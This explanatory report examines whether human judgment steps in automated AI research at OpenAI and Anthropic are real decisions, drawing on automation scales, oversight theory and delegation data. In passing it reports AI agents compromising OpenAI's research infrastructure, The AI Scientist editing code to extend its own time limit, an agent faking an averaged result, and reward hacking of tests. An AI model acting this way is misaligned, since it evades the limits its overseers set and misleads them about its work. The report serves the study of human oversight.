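# Human judgment steps in automated AI research and the case for preserving them

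## How AI research is done now and where people still decide

In automated AI research, AI agents do much of the design, coding, experimentation and analysis involved in developing AI. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), agents write much of the code for new systems and run many of the experiments. People there still choose the problems, interpret the results and decide what goes into the next system. These are human judgment steps, points in the research process where a person chooses between viable options and the choice changes what happens next.

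People disagree about whether to keep such steps on purpose as AI improves. Supporters argue that the steps let people know what the research is finding and stop it. Opponents argue that a person who understands less than the AI adds delay or error, and perhaps a false sense of safety. Meanwhile, competition pushes companies to drop any step that slows them down.

### Models, training and agents

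The product of AI research is a model, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A computation called a training run sets the parameters automatically, and it can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This processing power, which developers call compute, is scarce, so choosing to run one experiment means forgoing others.

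Training a language model usually starts with having it predict the next token in passages from an enormous body of text. The training software calculates how a small change in each parameter would have made the correct token more probable, shifts all the parameters slightly in that direction, and repeats this a vast number of times. Reinforcement learning typically comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader (often another piece of software) scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. This can also strengthen unwanted behavior that scores well, such as making a program's tests pass without repairing it, so someone has to notice when that happens.

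An evaluation also consists of tasks and a scoring method, but researchers use it to measure a model without changing its parameters. It is informative only if the model was not trained on the tasks.

Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. The model issues a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the output to the model as new text, and the model issues another. An agent working on AI research might edit training code, launch an experiment, read the error log and rerun the experiment. It can also start other agents and divide the work among them.

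Agents of this kind help to build the next model, which may in turn make a better research agent. At the far end of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then build their own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines it as the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets the nearer goal of an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, with a target date of March 2028. OpenAI claims to have an automated "research intern" already, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also says that it does not yet know how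 to get safely all the way to full recursive self-improvement.

### One improvement from idea to finished model

Suppose a company's model handles short programming tasks well but loses track of long ones, and a researcher proposes to work on that. The company could instead use the same people and chips to make the model cheaper to run or less prone to inventing facts. No measurement settles which of these matters most, so someone has to choose.

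The researcher suspects that the tasks in reinforcement learning are too short. To test this, she has to decide what to vary, what to hold constant and what result would count against her idea. A full-size run would cost far too much for a first test, so she plans to train two copies of a small model with equal compute, one on the usual tasks and one on a mixture that includes longer tasks. She will then compare them on long tasks that neither copy has seen. Because two runs can differ by chance, she plans several of each.

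The next step is to build the experiment, which needs a supply of long tasks, a grader for them, changes to the training code and an evaluation. Engineers used to write all of this, but agents now write much of it. The small training runs then start on the cluster, where a person or an agent watches for crashed machines, bugs and signs that the model is exploiting the grader.

If the copy with the longer tasks scores higher, there are several possible explanations. The idea may work, some of the evaluation tasks may have slipped into the training data, the model may have found a trick that the grader rewards, or the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. Even a real gain in a small model can shrink or vanish in a large one. The researcher decides which explanation she believes, or orders another experiment to tell them apart, and bases the next round of work on her conclusion.

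If the result holds up, she reports it, and the change becomes a candidate for a core training run, which produces one of the company's main models. Such a run combines many changes that different teams tested separately, and two changes that each worked alone may interfere with each other. A failed small experiment is easy to abandon, but removing a change from a finished model may mean repeating the run, and by then agents running on the model may already be writing code for its successor.

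OpenAI describes its own process in much the same order, with the goal of getting a new improvement into one of its core models. The steps include catching bugs and unsafe or misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what the developers intended) during training. A failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

### Six phases of research work

In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, set out to list the tasks that make up AI research. O\*NET is a database of about a thousand US occupations and their tasks, which economists use to estimate which jobs a technology affects. Its entries are too coarse for AI research. The closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and its first task, analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, could describe almost anything an AI engineer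 does. Epoch AI compiled more than sixty narrower tasks from earlier literature and brainstorming, and grouped them into six phases. The "Run" phase, for instance, divides into monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping the hardware working, and keeping the user-facing service stable.

In its list of research tasks, Epoch tried to separate those that AI might automate at very different times. It made especially fine distinctions between tasks that call for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. It considered organising the list by stage of training but decided against it, partly because work such as writing experiment code recurs at every stage.

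The table below lists the phases as OpenAI summarised them when it classified how its own researchers use agents. The last column marks the decisions that the companies say people still make.

| Phase | Work it covers | In the example above | Decision still with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Choosing long tasks as the problem; later, admitting the change to the core run | Problem choice; what to build on |
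| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | The guess about task length and the plan to compare two copies | – |
| Build | Code and datasets | The tasks, the grader, the training code | – |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | The small runs and the core run | – |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Working out why one copy scored higher | Interpretation |
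| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | The report to whoever plans the core run | – |

### What the companies say people still decide

The marks in the table come mainly from two statements. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people "still set our research priorities" and "judge which ideas and results to pursue". It also said that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described nearly the same division between human and AI work. It divides building a model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, working out what to try next). In both, Anthropic found that Claude could often work out the method once a person had set the goal, but was still much weaker at choosing goals.

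Anthropic compares this with how its employees' work changes as they gain experience. A new engineer gets a task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and designs the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says people are still better at research taste and judgment, by which it means telling important problems from unimportant ones, knowing which findings to believe, and recognising when to give up on an approach.

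In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, people chose an open problem in AI safety and wrote the scoring rubric. The problem was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. AI agents working in parallel proposed hypotheses, tested them, and shared findings with each other, and they designed every experiment themselves. Anthropic considers setting the direction the only meaningful human role in the project. That role was still considerable, because the rubric determined what would count as success.

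AI researchers had expected people to keep more of the research work. In 2024, all the participants in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation tasks such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. About two years later, Anthropic's agents were forming and testing hypotheses for a problem that people had set.

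OpenAI supports its statement with one measurement. It sorted the tokens its coding agents produced by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is consistent with people doing the planning, but it is weak evidence because decisions take few words. An agent can recommend one experiment over another in a single line, which adds almost nothing to the token count but may determine the next month of work.

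Fortune (2026) introduced OpenAI's statement as an assurance that humans remain in charge, which is a somewhat stronger claim than a list of who decides what. To be in charge of research, people need the authority and the practical ability to redirect or stop it. They also need to know enough about the work and its findings to notice in time when something is wrong. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its staff were able to stop part of the research, but they did so after the compromise had happened and been discovered.

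Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the available information on automated AI research as coming almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Closer access has helped only in part. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was studying speed rather than who makes the decisions, but outsiders would need the same kind of access to verify the decisions.

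### Epoch AI's automation scale

There are many arrangements between a person doing a task unaided and an AI doing it alone, and Epoch AI distinguishes them by rating each task on its list from 0 to 5.

| Level | Label | What the AI does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Not used | Adds nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing a write-up | The work, in the same way as before |
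| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task to a meaningful degree | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the calls and fits the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the task end to end | Little or nothing |

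Anthropic adopted the scale for *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, which is where the labels AL0 to AL5 (for "automation level") come from. Epoch's level 5 allows for a little human involvement, whereas AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, means that an AI system would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with no human in the loop. A company where the only human involvement is one person signing off each finished model might therefore meet Epoch's level 5 but not AL5. In August 2026, Anthropic placed about a quarter of its AI research and development at AL4. It placed none of the areas it measured at AL5, as Raj's *AI is now building AI* also reported.

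Epoch calls its ratings quite subjective and warns that the list describes how people do research now. Future AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, and some tasks, such as writing a memo of key takeaways, might disappear if AI systems can pass findings to one another in some other way. The scale also poses a difficulty for questions about control, because it measures how much of a task the AI does and not how important the remaining part is. At level 4, the person approves the output. That may be the most consequential decision in the project, or the person may approve output that nobody has read.

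The three decisions in the table of phases stay with people today largely because people are still better at them. Anthropic expects this may not last. It says that adding data and compute might never produce the judgment of a great researcher, but also that research taste could be another capability AI systems lack for a while and then acquire. If they do acquire it, a company that wants people to keep making these decisions will need another reason. Which of the decisions matter for keeping people in control of AI development, and should people keep any of them once AI could make them?

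## What makes a step a real human decision

Whether people should keep these decisions depends partly on what counts as making a decision. A company could name a human approver for every experiment and every finished model without those approvers actually deciding anything.

In the long-task example, the researcher's decision about whether the higher score reflects a real gain is a judgment step, because a different conclusion would change the direction of the following weeks of work. Several other roles look similar to hers on an organisation chart.

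*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) separates who performs an activity from who has authority over it. For example, an agent can write all the code for an experiment that a person chose, or a person can spend a week in the laboratory following an agent's plan. Authority can also be divided, with different participants holding the power to propose, approve, redirect or stop an activity. An agent acting as critic may find a serious flaw but be unable to halt the work.

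Monitoring gives a person information, but it leads to a decision only if she can respond to what she sees. Formal approval records that someone agreed, without showing whether she weighed the alternatives or was clearing a queue. A veto gives its holder real but narrow power, because she can reject the agents' proposals but cannot make her own. If the agents respond to each rejection with a slightly altered version, she can delay a line of research but cannot choose a different one.

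The law can hold someone responsible regardless of what that person was able to do. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. Yet *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) points out that on an Airbus in its normal flight mode, the computers override any pilot action that would take the plane outside its safe limits.

### Four tests

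A step is a real human decision if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

- Are there live alternatives, meaning at least two options that a competent person could reasonably choose?
- Does the person have information that the AI did not select?
- Is there time to use that information?
- Would a different answer change what happens?

A person can choose between live alternatives without affecting what happens, as when a researcher picks one of two experiments and the agents run both anyway. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call such options pseudo-options and give the example of a stop button that does not work. Conversely, refusing to release the only model a company has ready would change a great deal, but if nobody has prepared for a refusal, the person signing may not see it as something she could actually do.

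The information test gets harder to pass as agents do more of the work, because nearly every fact about an experiment then reaches people through an agent. Whether a step passes depends on who decides which facts people see. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory that tested coding agents on data about how fruit flies move when a light goes on and off. The agent was supposed to average the speed of each fly and then average across the group. Its output file had values inside the range that the scientists had set as correct, so anyone who saw only the file would have accepted it. When the scientists went through the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly to stand in for all the others, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

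The record of those steps also came from a machine, but the agent had not chosen which parts the scientists could read. A person's own knowledge of the subject is also independent information. In another task, the lead researcher knew that a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he could tell from a simple plot whether the analysis had gone wrong early on.

Full access to a run's log is of little use to someone without time to read it. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking their one short answer would mean reading a 7,230-word log, which takes about half an hour.

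Zheng and colleagues similarly count an approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. Sterz and colleagues add that the supervisor needs intentions that fit the role and self-control, which a job can undermine by being so dull that her attention wanders. For example, an approver whose bonus depends on the launch date may meet all of Zheng and colleagues' conditions and still not be looking for reasons to stop.

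### Informed and in charge

Knowing enough to notice a problem (being informed) is separate from being able to redirect or stop the work (being in charge). Sterz and colleagues make much the same distinction and argue that effective oversight needs both epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would help) and causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference).

Being informed about a decision and having authority over it don't always go together. A safety researcher may read every report, spot a problem early and have no say over the training run. An executive may sign every release without understanding any of them. Together, they can make an informed decision only if the researcher's warning reaches the executive in time and the executive can tell that it matters.

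A person may also have permission to stop something but not the ability. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists authority alongside skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and coordination with others who share the job. It treats the feasibility of an intervention separately, including the effort and cost involved. An engineer may be free to halt a training run on thousands of chips, but if a false alarm would be very expensive, she may wait for more certainty until it is too late.

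The tests on information and time mainly check whether a person is informed, and the tests on live alternatives and consequences mainly check whether she is in charge.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) notes that people now use it in many other contexts for the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps, situations where no one is responsible for what an artificial system does.

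*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the phrase "meaningful human control" a philosophical basis. It argues that being "in the loop" is not enough for control. For example, a person whose task is to press a button whenever a light comes on may have too little information and too few options to influence the process. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

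A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that if either had been different, the behaviour would have changed to match. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies without error. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

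Research agents can also produce acceptable results for the wrong reasons, or get around a human decision. The company Sakana AI built a system called The AI Scientist to carry out whole research projects, within a time limit that a person had set for each experiment. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it instead of making the experiments faster, as it should have.

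Tracking therefore covers something the four tests miss, because they apply to a person at the moment of choosing. A choice can pass all four and still fail to shape the result. A researcher who decides to work on long tasks has made a real decision, but she controls the research that follows only if the agents' many smaller choices reflect her reason for that decision.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that the military will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets the condition, because no one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.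 The same could happen at an AI company if its engineers know how an agent takes shortcuts but leave the matter to whoever approves the release, while the approver assumes that the engineers would have stopped anything serious.

Tracing also applies the tests to earlier decisions. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. Similarly, someone with no real decision to make today may have made one months ago, when she chose the agents' permissions or set the schedule for reviews.

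Neither condition guarantees a good outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war has meaningful control over it and is therefore culpable. They also leave open whose reasons a system should track. Agents that perfectly follow an executive's wishes may be under human control in this sense even if the researchers or the public would object.

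### Blame without control

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's analogy, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology by making it appear faultless.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room did not directly show the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which was misleading because it stayed full. Press coverage over the following weeks focused on human error. In Elish's view, the operators knew something was wrong but did not have enough information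 or authority to correct it.

The crew of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, had a different problem. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot stopped working, and one pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Elish judges that the pilots had enough information to respond, but that the system had left them badly placed to use it. Two of the three had flown mainly in highly automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand. Neither pilot could tell from the controls what the other was doing. Late in the descent, the computer treated the more extreme readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning, so the warning came back on each time a pilot made the right correction.

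People without control do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The technicians had almost no way of knowing about the overdoses, and the manufacturer got the blame. Elish attributes this partly to timing, since the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault.

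Elish adds a caution about evidence to the four tests. A name on an approval form indicates whom people are likely to blame, and a company may present the form as proof of human control. But whether that person had any control can be judged only by the information, time and options she actually had. A company may even have a reason to keep an approval step that fails every test, because it benefits from having someone to blame even if she can't prevent anything. Passi and Singh see this risk for supervisors of AI agents, who may be better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm.

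### Hard cases

Suppose a researcher picks one of five ideas that an AI proposed. Co-Scientist, a system for generating scientific hypotheses, works roughly this way. According to Zheng and colleagues, its agents generate and rank hypotheses, and a human scientist then selects which ones to test by experiment. The researcher has real alternatives, she may have plenty of time, and the agents will pursue whatever she picks. The information test is harder to pass, because the AI selected the options she is choosing from.

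Whoever writes a menu can shape the choice by omitting options, describing some more favourably than others, or placing a preferred option next to four weak ones. If the AI omits every idea that would require a slower, more careful training run, the researcher can compare the five options closely and never learn that such ideas existed. Zheng and colleagues call this effective influence, as distinct from formal authority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an extreme version from moral philosophy, in which a captain orders Jim to select one prisoner to be shot and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. Jim chooses, but on the analysis they cite, the responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the choice.

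People may not feel less responsible for a choice when someone else narrows their options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, with up to seven seconds to choose a response to each. A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of six possible responses available. Participants with a single response felt less responsible for a crash, but the experiment found no significant difference between two responses and six. Participants could also reject every response, but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. They were not experts, and the AI removed the least suitable responses, so the experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how much control they would have if the options were biased. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that researchers' sense of having chosen freely is good evidence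 about the options they were given. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices.

Short lists of options can also help. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which a machine offers a set of possible answers that has a guaranteed minimum probability of containing the correct one. On certain classification tasks, restricting people to that set made the joint decisions more accurate. But the guarantee makes sense only where a correct answer exists, and nobody can offer an equivalent for a list of research ideas. The researcher's choice becomes more clearly her own if she can add an idea to the list, see what the AI rejected, or write down her own ideas before reading the list.

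A manager who approves 200 changes a day has less than two and a half minutes for each, even if he does nothing else for eight hours. He is formally in charge because he can refuse any of them, but he has too little time to judge all but the simplest. Most of his approvals are probably rubber stamps that he would have given whatever the changes contained. He may still make a real decision if he works out which ten changes deserve an hour of attention, or which kinds should always get that hour before they reach the system. If an agent picks the ten for him, he is again only choosing among options selected by someone else.

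A director who sets one goal a year passes all four tests on the day she sets it, provided she knows the field and has not just taken the goal from an AI's list. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the idea that control always requires a person close to the action in space and time, though they doubt that following official procedures is enough if the person in command cannot assess the system. For the rest of the year, the director's control depends on whether the agents track her reasons and whether she understands what they can do. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) describes a mobile robot that ran chemistry experiments on its own while researchers set the boundaries, interpreted the trends and guided changes of direction. A director who returns only after twelve months does the first of these jobs and leaves the others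 to the agents. She has made an important decision, but until she returns she is not informed about the work or, in practice, in charge of it.

Someone who chooses between two proposals by tossing a coin has the opposite problem. Either proposal could be selected, the result affects what happens, and she may have all the information and time she wants, but she does not use them. If strong evidence turned up against one proposal, the coin would be just as likely to select it, so the selection does not depend on her reasons. Her judgment step was the decision to toss the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold people accountable for that decision, since anyone who tosses a coin knows that the result is random and cannot blame the coin. Tossing a coin may be sensible if she has already judged the proposals equally promising. Drawing lots among an AI's five ideas would even remove the influence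 of the AI's ranking, though not the influence of which ideas it left out.

The table applies the distinction to the three decisions that the companies say people still make, assuming that each passes the four tests.

| Decision | Does it keep people informed? | Does it keep people in charge? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the research problem | Only a little. The person learns what the options are, but not what the work will find | At the outset. Redirecting the work later takes another decision |
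| Interpreting the results | Yes. It is the most direct way to notice that something is wrong | Only if the person's conclusion determines what the agents do next |
| Deciding what goes into the next model | Only as far as the person understands the evidence for each change | Yes. A refusal keeps a change out while it is still cheap to do so |

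## How much judgment AI researchers already hand over

AI companies have published more about how much work their agents do than about which decisions the agents make. The two are hard to separate because nearly every instruction leaves some decisions to the agent. Suppose the researcher in the long-task example asks an agent to write a grader. If she has already defined what counts as a finished task, she is delegating little judgment. If she hasn't, the agent will choose a definition as it writes the code, and unless she checks it, she has delegated a decision that could determine the result of her experiment.

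The published figures suggest that people at these companies still make most decisions about what to work on but leave most decisions about how to do it to agents. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and much of it relies on AI models to read and grade the records.

### Agent work at OpenAI

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. With an eight-hour workday, that is nearly 25 hours of agent running time for each day a person works. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total human working time.

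An hour of an agent's running time can represent much more or much less than an hour of human work. An agent may write in minutes what would take an engineer a day, or spend a night monitoring an uneventful training run. Use also varies widely among researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

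The volume affects judgment mainly by dividing people's attention. OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once, and someone doing that can't follow each agent's choices as closely as if she were running only one.

The agents' output grew in every category of research work between January and August, though high-level planning remained a very small part of it. Some of the clearest growth was in technical help and in monitoring training runs, which also involve judgment. For example, an agent monitoring a run may have to decide whether an odd reading is worth reporting, and the researcher may never hear about the readings it dismisses.

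Technical help used to come from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments were failing, but attendance has declined this year and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels have also fallen. OpenAI sees this as relief from a bottleneck, and it probably is. But an agent told to fix an error may not ask why the experiment is being run that way, as a colleague might.

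OpenAI's best evidence of how much people still steer agents is a study of whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and grouped the tasks by how long each would probably take a person. Over the most recent six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks.

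The figure also means that agents completed some tasks of this length, possibly close to half of them, without any intervention. In those cases the agent made every choice between the request and the result. The figure doesn't cover later review, so the researcher may have examined the result carefully or accepted it at a glance. The figure also doesn't distinguish an intervention that changed the direction of the work from one that supplied a missing file.

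OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which makes the success rates more reliable but less informative about judgment. It is fairly easy to tell whether an agent repaired a broken program, but much harder to tell whether it was right to abandon a line of research. The excluded sessions may therefore contain many of the decisions that matter most.

### Anthropic's automation ratings

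Anthropic's ratings on Epoch AI's scale measure the degree of delegation more directly. Raj reported that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" (AL4) rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64 percent was at AL3, which means close human direction was still the most common arrangement.

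The move from AL3 to AL4 shifts a lot of judgment to the AI. At AL3, the researcher in the long-task example might specify the two training mixtures, correct the grader and decide which runs to repeat. At AL4, she might ask Claude to find out whether longer tasks help and receive a finished analysis several days later. She would still supervise and could reject the conclusion, but Claude would have made most of the choices that led to it.

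Some reports used stronger words than "leads", such as "drives" in Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. "Drives" could suggest that Claude sets the direction of the research, whereas at AL4 a person still makes the high-level request.

Anthropic produced the ratings by examining internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was largely rating its own share of the work.

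This method could overstate Claude's contribution, because a researcher who changes her mind on a walk may leave no record of it, while an agent's work usually leaves a long one. It could also understate Claude's contribution. If she posts a plan that Claude suggested, the record may show the idea as hers. A model may also misjudge work by another copy of itself, for example by treating a confident write-up as evidence that the analysis was complete.

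Anthropic's incentives are also mixed, because a high figure helps sell its product and a low one reassures people who worry about losing control. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is probably better evidence than either number alone, if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

Anthropic also reported on more than a billion agent "decisions" in August, but these were much smaller than judgment steps. About 30,000 agents ran at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked each of their actions before it took effect, blocking about one in 47,000. Software therefore does most of the stopping at this level too, and only about 50 cases a week, from a separate monitoring system, reach a person.

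### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to counting decisions. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. The roughly 235,000 users came from many occupations, so the results describe Claude Code users in general, not AI researchers specifically.

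Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session, sort them into planning and execution decisions, and attribute each one to Claude or the user. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

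Anthropic summarises this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. That fits the averages, but it leaves out the roughly 30 percent of planning decisions that Claude made while a person was there to make them. Those can include deciding what counts as done, which may be a minor matter in ordinary programming, such as whether to add one more test, but in research could be the standard of success for the whole experiment. Because the average gives every decision equal weight, readers can't tell from it whether people kept the important ones.

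A typical session had about four turns, each with one message from the user followed by around ten actions and 2,400 words of output from Claude. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions.

The people who knew most about their task set off the longest chains of actions, so a long chain does not always mean lost judgment. Each message from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with twelve actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Anthropic also found verified success, which required hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15 percent of novice sessions and in 28 to 33 percent of sessions at intermediate level or above. One explanation is that a precise instruction settles the important questions in advance, so the agent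 makes fewer decisions even when it takes many actions.

That comparison is partly circular. Models judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A user could therefore look more expert than she was because her session went smoothly. Anthropic compared sessions that involved the same kind of work and had similar estimated value, which addresses some other explanations but not this one.

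Anthropic checked its classifiers against automatic records, and more than 90 percent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. But it is far easier to log a changed file than to log whose idea the change was. For example, if a user arrives with a plan that another AI system wrote, the transcript may show her making every planning decision.

The study also left out non-interactive use, in which an agent works without exchanging messages with a person. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. Much of automated AI research is non-interactive, with agents starting other agents and running experiments overnight, so people probably make less than 70 percent of the planning decisions in that research.

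### What Anthropic's staff reported

Interviews can help explain why people hand over one task and keep another, which transcripts can't show. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed internal use of Claude Code. Respondents used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of it.

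Staff said they tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring. They kept high-level thinking and design decisions that depended on taste or knowledge of the organisation. One security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that it took experience to see what was wrong with it. To keep making such judgments, the engineer had to know enough to overrule a plausible suggestion.

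Many respondents said the boundary keeps shifting. Over the six months before the study, code design and planning grew from 1 percent to 10 percent of internal Claude Code use, and the number of actions Claude typically took before needing human input rose from about ten to about twenty. The best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, so the study is more useful as a baseline than as a description of current practice.

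One engineer compared delegating to AI with using Google Maps. The engineer first used the app for unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and eventually for the daily commute, trusting that it had considered all the options. People can give up a judgment step this way without a policy or a deliberate decision. Each successful result makes the next check seem a little less necessary, and they may not notice when they stop checking.

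The survey answers are imprecise. Some people took "fully delegate" to mean work that needed no checking, and others included work that needed a light check. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in bands of 20 percentage points, so someone who delegated nothing and someone who delegated nearly a full day's work each week would both be in the lowest band.

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. Anthropic's staff reported an average productivity gain of 50 percent, but the company acknowledged earlier METR research in which experienced developers working on familiar code overestimated how much AI had sped them up. Researchers may likewise misjudge how many decisions they still make, since someone who accepts nine of an agent's ten suggestions may mainly remember the one she rejected.

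METR criticised another of Anthropic's staff surveys in its external review of the company's February 2026 risk report. In the report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Its argument relied partly on the survey, which asked how staff used the model. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its objections included the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

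METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but for other reasons, including its own evaluation results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It recommended that future surveys use a larger sample, more finely graded answers and different framing. It also wanted Anthropic to report other kinds of evidence that might reveal a change sooner.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report, also kept the criticism that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. Evidence about judgment has the same gap. A survey might find that no one thinks the model could replace a researcher, even though its respondents already let the model choose most of their experiments.

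### Delegation outside AI companies

Researchers in other fields had handed over much less by early 2026. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March. Of these, 81 percent had used generative AI in their research, but only 20 percent used a coding agent more than once a week.

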